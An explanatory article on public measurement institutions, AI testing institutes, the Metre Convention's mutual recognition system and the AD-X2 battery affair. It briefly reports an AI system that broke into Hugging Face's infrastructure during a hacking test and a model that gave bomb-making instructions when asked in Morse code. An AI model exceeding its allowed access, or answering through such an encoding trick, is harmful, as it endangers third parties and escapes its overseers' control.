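# Public measurement institutions and the governance of advanced AI

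## What measurement institutions do, and what AI testing bodies are

Public measurement institutions are government-backed bodies that maintain a country's measurement standards, develop methods of measuring, and help different people's measurements agree. Examples include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), founded in 1900, in the United Kingdom. Since 2023, governments have also set up bodies to test advanced AI models, some of them inside these older institutions. Advocates hope that the methods used to make measurements of weight and voltage trustworthy can also help governments oversee AI.

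### From a shop scale to the kilogram

Every so often, a state or local inspector tests a supermarket's scales by putting known weights on them and comparing the readings. NIST's *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* explains how those weights are checked. The inspector's "field" weights usually come in steps of 1, 2 and 5 pounds, enough to load a typical grocery scale to its 30-pound limit. Moisture and wear alter them slightly, so a state or local laboratory compares them from time to time with its own working standards. The laboratory checks those standards against reference weights from NIST, and NIST checks the reference weights against the official kilogram.

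In metrology, the science of measurement, the *measurand* is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. An accurate scale can still measure the wrong quantity. The weight of a package of frozen shrimp, for example, can include ice, so inspectors thaw random packages to make sure that customers are not paying for it. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, an article on the field's standard dictionary, says that analysts have to think clearly about what they are going to measure and announce it.

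*Calibration* is the comparison that links one level of the chain to the next. JCGM, the international committee behind that dictionary, defines it in two steps. The laboratory first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of a standard, then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. Both steps carry some doubt. *Measurement uncertainty* quantifies that doubt as a range within which the true value is believed to lie, with a stated level of confidence. Uncertainty grows with every step down from the kilogram to the shop. Whether that matters depends on the goods. An error of a hundredth of a pound costs $10 on truffles at $1,000 a pound, but almost nothing on bananas.

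A result has *traceability* if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links it to a common reference, with the uncertainty of each step stated. *Metrological Traceability*, NIST's guide to the subject by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, says that only results can be traceable, not laboratories or instruments, and that owning a device NIST once calibrated proves very little. A traceable result may also be useless if its documented uncertainty is too large for the job. Under NIST policy, the provider of a result is responsible for supporting the claim of traceability, and the user is responsible for judging whether the claim is valid.

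### Four jobs that people run together

Measuring something and acting on the result involves four separate jobs: defining a measure, carrying out a measurement, vouching for those who measure, and deciding what follows from a result, such as whether a shop may go on using its scale. The other three jobs do not settle that decision.

Metrology institutes and the bodies that write technical standards define the measures. A "standard" can be a physical reference, such as a weight, or a document that sets out requirements or a test method. Laboratories and inspectors do the measuring. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer on how people check products against requirements, distinguishes this work from any statement that the product passes. A test produces data. A manufacturer's statement that its product meets the requirements is a *supplier's declaration*,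 while the same statement from an independent body is *certification*.

*Accreditation* is a formal finding by an authorised body that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do specified work. Accreditation alone does not give a laboratory the power to approve anything.

*Vehicle & Axle-Load Scales* (2003), a training text for American inspectors, explains that each jurisdiction's laws set how often inspectors must visit and when they may approve, reject or seize a scale. NIST helps draft model laws and trains inspectors, but each state makes its own rules. The British entries in the table below follow the government's guide, *The UK's National Quality Infrastructure*.

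| Job | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the measure | NIST, for measurement standards and many test procedures | NPL for measurement standards; the British Standards Institution for written ones |
| Carrying out the measurement | State and local inspectors; public and private laboratories | Testing, calibration and inspection bodies; local Trading Standards officers |
| Vouching for those who measure | NIST's voluntary accreditation programme for laboratories, among others | The United Kingdom Accreditation Service |
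| Deciding what follows | For shop scales, the states and their inspectors | The Office for Product Safety and Standards; local authorities |

As the table shows, one body can hold several jobs. The inspector who tests a scale may also reject it, and NIST defines, calibrates and accredits. The risk is that readers mistake one job for another, and NIST has rules against this. According to Possolo and colleagues, its calibration results apply only to the device tested, at the time of the test, and nobody may use them to suggest that NIST endorses the product. A government body that tests an AI model and publishes a score faces the same problem, and the score attracts far more public attention.

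### What an AI evaluation is

An AI *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Suppose a government wants to know how well a model can break into computer networks. Testers build a hundred practice networks, each with a hidden file to retrieve. They write a prompt, which is the text that instructs the model, and give the model tools, such as a command line, and a limit on time and computing power. The model attempts each task, perhaps several times, and a scoring rule turns each attempt into a pass or a fail. A computer can check whether the model retrieved a hidden file, but a person or a second AI model has to grade an essay or a piece of laboratory advice. The public usually sees the result as a rate, such as 63 of the 100 tasks solved.

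Each of those choices can change the score. Better tools or a longer budget might turn 63 into 75. Testers call the work of getting a model to show its full ability *elicitation*, and a low score can mean either a weak model or weak elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, reports that tests of the "values" of AI systems can produce very different results depending on simple details of the experiment. It also describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. It concludes that tests at that time could not rule out a given harmful capability.

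The rate itself is also uncertain. Possolo and colleagues, who were not writing about AI, work through a similar problem. A technician finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells in a blood sample. The technician should report 63 give or take 8, because another smear from the same patient would give a different count. They add that counting requires two standards, the whole numbers and a definition of what counts as a neutrophil, and that no system of units supplies the definition.

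An AI test likewise needs an agreed definition of the task and of success. If the hundred practice networks are a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 63% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way at 95% confidence. This margin covers only chance variation from sampling. It doesn't include uncertainty about the prompt, the tools, the grading or *construct validity*, meaning whether the test measures the concept it is said to measure.

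Outsiders find it hard to check a developer's own results because the developer controls nearly every step. It holds the model, chooses the tasks, writes the prompts, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and picks which results to publish. The version under test may differ from the version on sale. Nobody else can repeat the test if the tasks stay secret, but making them public may put the answers into the next model's training data. A bare percentage in a product announcement gives a prospective user only the score. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) lists what else the user needs: the conditions of the test, the uncertainty in the results, and how far the results apply to the user's own setting.

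In Carnahan and Phelps's terms, such an announcement is at best a supplier's declaration. These declarations are legitimate, and industries generally use them where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards. For children's products, by contrast, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires tests by an independent third party. Few people would expect a failure to do little harm when a model can help with cyberattacks.

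Independent testing of AI requires access to the model, but developers have real secrets to protect. Song and colleagues propose an arrangement in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and the developer cannot see which tests the evaluator runs. They consider such secure methods possible, but leave open how much access each type of test requires.

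### AI institutes

An *AI institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for doing so. The first date from 2023, and many were originally called "AI safety institutes". *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) adopts a description of them as "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), their international network had ten members by July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most institutes are not regulators. They define measures and carry out measurements, while any power to stop a product lies with others. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which helps to enforce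 the AI Act.

### The case for public measurement

Several groups argue that AI oversight needs metrology. Among researchers, Song and colleagues find that current AI risk assessment generally lacks standardisation, repeatability and precision. They argue that this matters because companies and regulators set thresholds, levels of measured capability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back. If measurement is imprecise, a cautious decision-maker has to set the threshold well below the point of real danger. More precise measurement would allow a smaller safety margin and make it possible to compare one system with another. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as of government institutes, so some people whose products would be measured share the complaint. Still, a research agenda sets out what its signatories want and is not evidence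 that the work will succeed.

NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* argues that the institutes are suited to AI work because they have long experience of quantifying uncertainty, can supply reference datasets of known quality, and have no stake in which company wins. NPL's own AI projects concern narrow tasks such as heart-rhythm analysis, mammography and pollen classification. In these projects, what is being measured is fairly clear, since a scan either shows a tumour or does not. A general-purpose model that can write both poetry and malware is much harder to measure, and NPL's record with narrow systems does not show that its methods will transfer. The paper is also partly a pitch for business and includes plans for an on-demand service.

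The British government is funding a trial of the idea. In January 2026 NPL announced that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and includes a research programme focused on highly capable systems, according to the notice on Find a Tender (2026), the UK's public procurement site. In September the centre was still asking the public for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first. China is moving in the same direction. 王 (2026) reported in May, in *两部门发文布局人工智能计量能力建设*, that two state agencies had issued guidelines meant to make AI performance measurable, comparable and traceable, with reference and test datasets and 14 priority sectors.

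Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves. Taylor compares AI testing to chip manufacturing. A manufacturer that tests only the finished wafer learns only that it failed, while one that measures at each step learns which step went warong in time to fix it. Most AI testing today is like testing the finished wafer. Taylor's main example is from the summer of 2026, when a system using OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure during a test of the system's hacking ability. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in on its own, and OpenAI took another five days to realise that its test was the cause.

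Taylor wants NIST's AI testing centre to publish a set of standardised evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. Federal agencies would then buy only systems that come with evidence from those tests showing which constraints were checked, by what method, and with what uncertainty. NIST has run a similar scheme for cryptographic products since 1995, and Taylor credits it with creating a market for trustworthy ones. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has made a rival proposal for a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

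The objection is fair, but Taylor's own plan partly shares the problem, since it would place the public evaluators alongside the company teams that build the models. Its safeguard is to publish the method so that anyone could check it and repeat the measurement. One worry is that public tests show an adversary what to evade. Taylor answers that cryptography settled the matter long ago, with algorithms that people trust because they are public.

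The comparison with ciphers is limited because a good cipher stays strong after its design is public, while a test becomes easier once people have read the questions. Song and colleagues want evaluation materials kept secure for this reason. A workable compromise is to publish the method and withhold the questions. NIST may be moving toward this approach, since its AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

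### The case against

Metrologists have long measured properties that have no unit, so the lack of a unit for dangerousness is, on its own, a weaker objection to AI testing than it seems. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks a mineral's hardness by which of ten reference minerals, from talc to diamond, it scratches. Possolo and colleagues accept that such a value can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises, even without an SI unit. AI testers could in principle agree on references too, but theirs would be harder to maintain, because a set of AI tasks loses its usefulness once models have trained on it, while talc stays equally soft however often it is used.

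Speed is a more serious problem. Taylor puts the release cycle of leading AI systems at six months, and many models change more often than that. The main international standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. NPL's paper concedes much of this. It says that scientific rigour makes rapid development difficult, that metrology institutes have far less money and far fewer staff than large technology companies, and that the continuing assessment of AI products is probably outside their remit. If a NIST calibration holds only for one device at the time of the test, a model's score may not hold after its developer updates the model. The best reply is that a test method can remain useful even as the products it tests are replaced, as the procedure for testing grocery scales has. It is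 not yet known whether AI test methods can do the same.

The sceptic's last point is that governments may need rules more than measurements. A company can report accidents, guard its models against theft and protect whistleblowers without anyone measuring what its models can do. Waiting for better measurement tools can also become a reason to do nothing. Song and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which early action may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. They also describe technical solutions as necessary for AI safety but "not sufficient".

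Some rules depend on measurement more than others. A duty to report accidents can work without metrology, but nobody can tell who has broken a ban on releasing models above a certain level of hacking ability until someone can measure that level within a margin that both the developer and the regulator accept.

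## The Metre Convention and mutual recognition among national laboratories

Agreeing on a measurement is harder when the seller's laboratory is in one country and the regulator is in another. Governments began to address this on 20 May 1875, when 17 nations signed the Metre Convention in Paris and set up a common bureau to keep the metre and the kilogram. In 1999 the national metrology institutes, such as NIST and NPL, added a system for testing one another's work and publishing the results. That system is a good guide to how much effort it would take for AI institutes to trust each other's findings in the same way.

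### One kilogram for everyone

The Convention created three bodies. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French initials) has its laboratories at Sèvres, outside Paris. A committee of metrologists, the CIPM, directs the bureau, and a General Conference of delegates from the member governments, the CGPM, has authority over both. Each state has one vote at the Conference, according to BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026). The treaty at first covered only mass and length, according to Wikipedia's *Metre Convention*. The bureau has stayed small, with about 70 permanent staff by its own count, and the national institutes do most of the measuring.

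In 1889 the first General Conference adopted a bar and a cylinder, both of platinum-iridium alloy, as the metre and the kilogram. The bureau measured each country's copies against these prototypes and reported the differences. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) describes this work as the first formal international comparison of mass and length standards. A country could then trace its weights through its own copy to the cylinder at Sèvres.

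This system was vulnerable because the cylinder's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, whatever happened to it. If a careless cleaning had removed some metal, the measured mass of everything else would have increased. Metrologists therefore took the cylinder out very rarely. When the bureau compared it with its copies around 1990, a century after its adoption, most of the copies had become heavier relative to it, typically by tens of micrograms. Nobody could tell whether the copies had gained mass or the prototype had lost it, because there was no more fundamental standard to compare them with.

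Fifty micrograms in a kilogram is 5 parts in 100 million, too little to matter when weighing groceries. It mattered to scientists because other units, including the ampere and the mole, depended on the kilogram, so any doubt about the cylinder also applied to those units.

By 1960 the bar that defined the metre was no longer stable enough for the needs of science and industry, according to *The Silent Benefactor* (2025), an article from NPL and the University of Surrey. Metrologists redefined the metre that year using the wavelength of light from krypton atoms, and again in 1983 using the speed of light. The kilogram took longer. According to CGPM's *On the future revision of the International System of Units, the SI*, the General Conference was encouraging experiments towards a new definition in 1999. The change took effect on 20 May 2019.

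The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics that relates the energy of light to its frequency. Any laboratory with the right apparatus can now use that number to determine a kilogram. One device, the Kibble balance, weighs an object against the electromagnetic force on a coil, and quantum electrical effects link that force to the Planck constant. Another method in effect counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon.

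Few laboratories own such equipment, and those that do still have to check their results against one another's. Salzenstein and colleagues describe two rounds of checks. In 2019 the laboratories' combined result was 18.8 micrograms below the kilogram kept by the bureau's working standards, with a standard uncertainty (roughly one standard deviation) of 7.5 micrograms. In the second round, from 2021 to 2022, it was 15.2 micrograms below, with an uncertainty of 7.4. The two combined results agree well, but the institutes decided not to let each laboratory issue its own kilogram yet. Since 2021 they have used a "consensus value" drawn from the comparisons, and they plan to keep it until the separate realisations agree more closely. The redefinition ended the world's dependence on one metal cylinder but made comparisons between laboratories more important.

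### Why the institutes signed an arrangement in 1999

Sharing a unit does not oblige anyone to trust a foreign laboratory's certificate. In the 1980s, many American regulators accepted an instrument only if its calibration was traceable to NIST, wherever its manufacturer was based. Henson (2015), then a director at the bureau, recalls in *The CIPM MRA* that this was slow and expensive for foreign companies and that NIST did not want the extra work.

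The larger trading nations solved the problem for themselves through bilateral agreements with NIST. Covering every pair among 40 countries this way would have required 780 agreements. Smaller countries were also likely to wait longest, since they traded too little to make an agreement with them urgent.

Accreditation bodies and regional groups of institutes also wanted a common system. The accreditation bodies needed some assurance that the national institutes at the top of the chain were as good as they claimed. The regional groups had begun to run their own comparisons and needed a way to link these to the global ones.

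The CIPM noticed the trend by 1983 and discussed a central scheme in 1986. Many institutes were not used to foreign colleagues reviewing their work, and some took time to accept the idea. The directors of 38 institutes and two international organisations finally signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement on 14 October 1999. It now covers 259 institutes, by BIPM's count.

### From a comparison to an accepted certificate

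The process starts with a *key comparison*, in which national institutes measure the same thing and publish how far each result is from a reference value. (The joint tests run by the international network of AI institutes are a rough counterpart.) Expert committees under the CIPM choose a limited set of these comparisons to test the main techniques in each field. For each comparison, they appoint a pilot laboratory, which writes a protocol covering what the participants will measure, how, in what order and by when.

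The pilot then circulates a travelling standard, such as a very stable weight. Each institute measures it and submits a result with a full account of its uncertainty. Salzenstein and colleagues explain that the pilot keeps measuring the standard during the tour, so that participants do not mistake a change in the object for a disagreement between laboratories.

The pilot uses the valid results to calculate a *reference value*, the group's best estimate of the true quantity. All participants review this calculation in a first draft of the report. When they agree, the second draft goes to the expert committee for approval.

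Each institute also receives a *degree of equivalence*. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), the text of the arrangement, defines this as two numbers rather than a pass or a fail: the institute's deviation from the reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation at 95% confidence. It also gives a deviation and an uncertainty for any two institutes compared with each other.

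An institute then declares its *calibration and measurement capabilities*, which are the services it offers to customers and the uncertainty it can achieve in each. For example, it might declare that it can calibrate one-kilogram weights to within 40 micrograms. Experts from the institute's own region review each claim, and then experts from other regions review it again. To prevent delays, a region that wants to review a batch of claims must say so within three weeks or lose its right to review that batch.

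The institute must also run a *quality system*, a set of documented procedures for equipment, staff, records and complaints, usually under the standard ISO/IEC 17025. It can ask either an accreditation body or its peers to assess this system, and the peers may visit the laboratory. The system matters because a comparison tests a laboratory at one moment, when its staff know that others are watching, and customers need the same care at other times.

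In the final step, the bureau publishes each institute's comparison results and approved claims in a free public database. Henson reports that by March 2015 the database held 898 key comparisons and almost 24,000 capability claims. Claims far outnumbered comparisons because each comparison supports many related services. Reviewers therefore have to judge how far a good result in one measurement is evidence of skill in another.

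### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose laboratories A, B and C weigh the same travelling standard of about one kilogram. They report masses 10, 20 and 80 micrograms above one kilogram, with standard uncertainties of 10, 10 and 20 micrograms respectively.

A plain average would be 36.7, but it would give C's result as much influence as the more precise ones. A common solution is to weight each result by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. A and B each get a weight of 1/100, and C gets 1/400, for a total of 0.0225. The weighted mean is then

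(10/100 + 20/100 + 80/400) ÷ 0.0225 = 22.2 micrograms.

The standard uncertainty of the weighted mean is one divided by the square root of the total weight, or 6.7 micrograms. This is smaller than any single laboratory's uncertainty because the mean combines information from all three.

C's difference from this reference value is 80 − 22.2, or 57.8 micrograms. The pilot calculates the uncertainty of that difference as the square root of 20² − 6.7², which is 18.9. It subtracts the second term because the mean includes C's own result and is therefore closer to it. Doubling 18.9 gives the *expanded uncertainty*, which corresponds to about 95% confidence.

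| Micrograms, except the last row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported deviation from 1 kg | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Standard uncertainty | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Difference from the reference value | −12.2 | −2.2 | +57.8 |
| Expanded uncertainty of the difference | 14.9 | 14.9 | 37.7 |
| Contribution to chi-squared | 1.5 | 0.05 | 8.3 |

A and B are both within their margins. C is out of line, since its difference of 57.8 is well beyond 37.7.

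The last row is a check on the whole group. For each laboratory, the pilot divides the difference from the mean by the laboratory's standard uncertainty and squares the result. The sum of these squares, called chi-squared, is 9.9. If all three laboratories had stated their uncertainties correctly, the sum would exceed 6.0 only one time in 20 and reach 9.9 less than one time in 100. At least one of the stated uncertainties is probably too small, so the organisers should reconsider whether 22.2 is a sensible reference value.

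They might leave C out. The mean of A and B is 15, and C's difference from it grows to 65, with an expanded uncertainty of 42.4. C is still out of line, now against a reference that it did not influence. But this does not prove that C is wrong, because A and B may share the same mistake if they used the same method. In the text of the arrangement, the CIPM notes that an individual participant may be closer to the true value than the reference is, and that in exceptional cases a committee can do without a reference value and publish only the differences between pairs of laboratories.

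A comparison tests whether a laboratory knows how accurate it is as much as whether it is accurate. If C had reported the same 80 micrograms with a standard uncertainty of 40 instead of 20, its result would have been consistent with the others, and chi-squared would have been only 3.1. A laboratory could exploit this by always stating a large uncertainty, but its customers would see the figure in the public database and could choose another laboratory.

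If a significant deviation persists, it is noted in the database, and the institute then has to withdraw the affected service or state a larger uncertainty for it. Since about 2005 the bureau has also been able to suspend a claim, hiding it from users until the institute supplies new evidence. Henson admits that some claims stayed suspended for long periods before the bureau introduced formal procedures for restoring or deleting them.

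### What the signatories promise

Signatories recognise the published degrees of equivalence of each other's standards. They also recognise each other's calibration and measurement certificates for the quantities and ranges listed in the database. An institute may sign up to the first commitment alone. The arrangement does not cover certificates for services outside the listed range, even those from a famous laboratory.

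The institutes' directors sign the arrangement with their governments' approval. The CIPM states that it is not a diplomatic treaty and creates no obligations in national or international law. It covers the institutes and does not necessarily bind regulators in their countries. No one else takes on responsibility for an institute's errors, and a director can withdraw from the arrangement with six months' notice.

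The mutual recognition arrangement gives a regulator good technical grounds to accept a foreign certificate, but the regulator may still refuse it.

Voluntary acceptance can still save a lot of money. Henson reports three examples from KRISS, South Korea's institute. In the largest, a Korean company was building two offshore oil platforms with about 10,000 measuring instruments for a customer in Russia, whose rules required traceability to Russian standards. Russia's institute relied on the arrangement to justify calibration in Korea, which saved $16 million. The other two examples saved $11 million and $5 million. These figures come from an institute that benefits from the arrangement, and three successes don't show how often regulators still refuse.

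*The Silent Benefactor* makes a broader case for the measurement system as a whole, arguing that it is very difficult to name an occasion when the system failed its users. Famous failures such as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 came from confusion between units, not from faults in the national standards. This is encouraging, although an error shared by all the leading laboratories might go undetected. The article concedes that arguments about what would happen without the system lack direct evidence.

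### Cost and delay

The arrangement's popularity has become a burden for the institutes that run it. Henson writes that the directors of the leading institutes expected a lot of work in the first few years but did not expect it to continue. The work continued because new countries joined, existing members added services, fields such as chemistry brought new kinds of measurement, and old comparisons had to be repeated. Staff at a few large institutes do a disproportionate share of the work of piloting comparisons and reviewing other institutes' claims.

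By 2015 the directors wanted changes, and a working group drawn from large and small institutes proposed them the next year. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) set the goal of keeping the total effort from rising further. The group wanted reviewers to spend their time where a mistake would do the most damage, and to skip the second, inter-regional review where they could justify it. It also wanted each comparison to support as many services as the science allowed.

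One recommendation suggests that some institutes had been collecting database entries as a mark of status. The group advised them to judge their success by the share of their services that the entries cover, rather than by the number of entries alone.

Not every field adopted lighter review. The chemistry committee had decided in April 2016 to keep its inter-regional review as it was, because some regions did not yet have enough experts to check claims on their own.

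The bureau then opened a redesigned database in 2019, and in January 2021 it published new versions of the arrangement's supporting documents, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). The 1999 text itself remains in force.

Comparisons are also slow, mainly because a single object has to visit one laboratory after another. The working group proposed limiting a global comparison of this kind to about three institutes from each region. Even then, 15 institutes from five regions would need two and a half years if each kept the object for two months, and the pilot would then have to analyse the results and get two drafts approved. This delay is tolerable only because a weight hardly changes during the tour.

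### Small countries

The limit of three institutes per region saves time, but it makes small countries more dependent on large ones. Global comparisons are already open mainly to the most capable laboratories. Other laboratories take part in regional comparisons, and their results are linked to the global reference value only through the few institutes that took part in both. CIPM warns that the uncertainty of this link depends on the number of such institutes and the quality of their results. A mistake by one of three linking laboratories may degrade a whole region's results.

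In 2015 European institutes had 10,737 capability claims in the database and African ones had 446. The gap partly reflects what customers in each region need and partly what institutes can afford. New Zealand's institute is small but well regarded, with around 30 scientific and technical staff. *Pathways to digitalisation at the Measurement Standards Laboratory of New Zealand* (Hall and Koo, 2025) reports that it maintains about 180 capabilities and issued about 260 measurement reports to customers in 2024. That averages fewer than two reports per capability, but the laboratory has to keep up the equipment, records and comparisons for all of them.

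Its owners accept this expense because the country needs measurements that others will recognise. A poorer country may reasonably buy calibrations abroad instead, but it then depends on a foreign institute's prices and priorities, much as exporters once depended on NIST.

The working group recommended that experienced institutes mentor newer ones, share templates and training, and take part in two-way comparisons, which are a cheaper way to gather evidence. It also wanted newer institutes to lead comparisons once they had enough experience, to spread both the work and the skills.

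Fees and voting rights are a separate difficulty. Since 1999 a country has been able to join the arrangement as an Associate of the General Conference, which carries no vote and at first cost as little as a tenth of the minimum fee for full members. In 2011 the General Conference doubled the lowest Associate fee to a fifth of that minimum and set rising fees for some Associates that put off full membership. Azerbaijan joined the arrangement in January 2015 but did not become a full member, with a vote, until August 2026, according to BIPM (2026).

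*The Silent Benefactor* estimates that the Convention's members account for over 98% of the world's economy, but many states remain outside it, often because of the cost. A resolution published by BIPM in 2022 asked the committee to study how other organisations handle membership and to review fees and rights. According to the minutes of the CIPM (2025), the leadership was preparing proposals that year for an observer status. In October 2026 the General Conference adopted a resolution on universal adherence to the Convention.

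### When good laboratories still disagree

Some disagreements between measurements remain unresolved despite repeated attempts to settle them. The best known concerns the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. The mutual recognition arrangement covers services that institutes sell, so it does not apply to a constant of nature, but some of the same laboratories have tried to measure this one.

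Careful modern experiments have produced values that differ by up to about 5 parts in 10,000, more than ten times the uncertainty that several of the teams claimed. One of the highest values came from the bureau at Sèvres itself. In 2018 a group in China published results from two methods. The group put the uncertainty of each at about 12 parts in a million, but the results differed by about 45 parts in a million.

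The most likely explanation is that some of the experiments contain undetected errors. Gravity between laboratory-sized objects is extremely weak, so a tiny tilt or a slight change in temperature can spoil a result. A stated uncertainty covers only the sources of error that the experimenters thought of. A weighted mean of all the values would have a very small uncertainty but deserve little trust, for the same reason as the mean of A, B and C. The committee that recommends values for physical constants has therefore stated a larger uncertainty than the individual experiments suggest.

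When laboratories' results disagree, teams have to take the experiments apart, exchange equipment and look for the fault, which can take decades. Adding more laboratories would not settle the disagreement. Such disagreements are rare in the measurements of weight and voltage used in trade, where the institutes understand their instruments much better. Institutes should expect more of them in a field with younger methods.

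### Starting earlier, with quantum technology

Metrology institutes have often built their international systems after an industry had grown up. They are trying to start sooner with quantum technology, which includes quantum computers and very sensitive sensors. Companies already advertise quantum computers by their error rates and number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), but buyers have trouble comparing machines that use different hardware and were tested in different ways.

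In June 2025 the leaders of the G7 countries backed a joint programme called NMI-Q. Eight institutes from the G7 countries and Australia, including NIST and NPL, signed a memorandum in Paris on 15 October and launched the programme publicly on 3 November. Kaneko (2026), who works at the Japanese institute that co-founded the programme, describes the plan in *Metrology for Quantum Hardware Standardization*. Expert groups will develop measurement methods, run the same tests in several laboratories, write good-practice guides and share what they learn with the bodies that write international standards.

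In the order Kaneko sets out for this work, institutes first show that a test gives consistent results in different laboratories, standards committees then turn it into an agreed document, and other bodies only then set up schemes to certify products against it. Without the first step, a committee may standardise a test that gives different results in two competent laboratories. The model for this order is VAMAS, a programme for advanced materials that grew out of the 1982 G7 summit at Versailles.

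The international committee for quantum standards has been holding discussions since 2025 and had eight working groups by February 2026, so it is writing standards while the institutes are still working out measurement methods. NMI-Q is early for metrology, but the committee may not wait for its results.

NMI-Q's small membership helps it move quickly. It took about four months to get from the leaders' endorsement to the memorandum, while the 1999 arrangement took 13 years from the first discussions to the signing ceremony. Other institutes can join NMI-Q's work if all the founders agree. The standards committee has a broader membership, and experts from China and South Korea already lead some of its working groups, so methods that the eight institutes settle on will still need acceptance from countries that had no part in choosing them.

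## Two tests of independence at the US standards bureau

Comparisons between laboratories can reveal a faulty measurement, but they are not designed to show whether a government has pressured its own institute. The American bureau has faced that problem twice. In 1953 a cabinet secretary removed its director after the bureau found a commercial product worthless. In 2006 the bureau published an encryption standard that many cryptographers now believe another government agency deliberately weakened. The bureau's data withstood the public pressure of 1953, but the hidden influence in the later case put the standard itself in doubt.

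### The battery additive

NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. In 1948 Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, was selling a powder, soon renamed AD-X2, that he said could revive dead batteries. His consultant was Merle Randall, a respected retired chemist from the University of California. The bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. Its chemists found that AD-X2 was essentially a mixture of two common salts, sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the bureau's official history. The bureau already considered such mixtures useless.

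Many customers swore by AD-X2, and their batteries may well have recovered. When a discharged lead-acid battery stands unused, the fine crystals of lead sulfate on its plates grow into a hard mass that resists charging. Slow charging, with some discharging in between, can often restore it. Ritchie told customers to charge the battery this way after adding the powder. Suppose that slow charging alone revives 70 of every 100 dead batteries. A garage that treats all 100 will see 70 recover and credit the powder. To learn whether the powder did anything, the garage would have to charge some untreated batteries the same way.

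The bureau's tests included untreated cells for this reason. By the spring of 1952, the Post Office, the Federal Trade Commission and committees of both houses of Congress were asking for tests. Allen Astin, the bureau's new director, tried to settle the matter with a procedure Ritchie had supplied. The staff treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's own people then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart.

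Ritchie rejected the result. The two sides had argued until a few days before the test about when to replace acid with water. Astin thought they had reached a compromise, but nobody had put it in writing, and Ritchie now called the change "a ruinous deviation" from his method.

In December 1952 the staff of the Senate's small business committee released results from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that seemed to contradict the bureau. Keith Laidler, a chemist whom Ritchie had hired, wrote in the press release that the results gave "complete support" to the manufacturer's claims. The MIT report drew no conclusion about the product's commercial value. The press release left out a comment by a member of the MIT team, who could not say that the effect did any good in normal use.

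The bureau repeated the MIT work within two months and confirmed one of the eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only at slow charging rates and in very dilute acid, which a battery contains when it is nearly flat. An ordinary mixture of the two salts behaved the same way as AD-X2.

### Astin's removal and return

After the Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953, the new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate. On 4 March Sheaffer ordered the bureau to stop giving the public information about battery additives. Someone in the department wanted the bureau to burn its main publication on the subject but settled for having the copies locked away. The head of the bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data so that it would survive.

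On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin to resign. A week later Weeks told senators that the bureau was not objective enough, because "they discount entirely the play of the market place".

Weeks also made the more reasonable point that a bad result from the bureau could ruin a small company, even though the bureau had no regulatory powers. Its policy was to neither endorse nor condemn named products, but in 1950 it had allowed a private group, the National Better Business Bureau, to name AD-X2 in a critical bulletin, and the group distributed 50,000 copies. The bureau published its own circular on additives in January 1951, and Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 during that year. The official history concludes that the bureau followed its policy throughout the affair, but it also describes the 1950 permission as a breach.

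Scientists treated Astin's removal as an attack on honest research. On 3 April employees found two dozen carnations at the gates with a card "in memory" of Astin, as History Today's *AD-X2* recounts. The American Physical Society warned that scientists would avoid government work, and as many as 400 bureau employees threatened to leave. Feeling was especially strong in the weapons divisions, whose head warned that resignations could delay the country's guided missile work. On 1 May Astin defended the bureau's work before some 500 physicists, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024).

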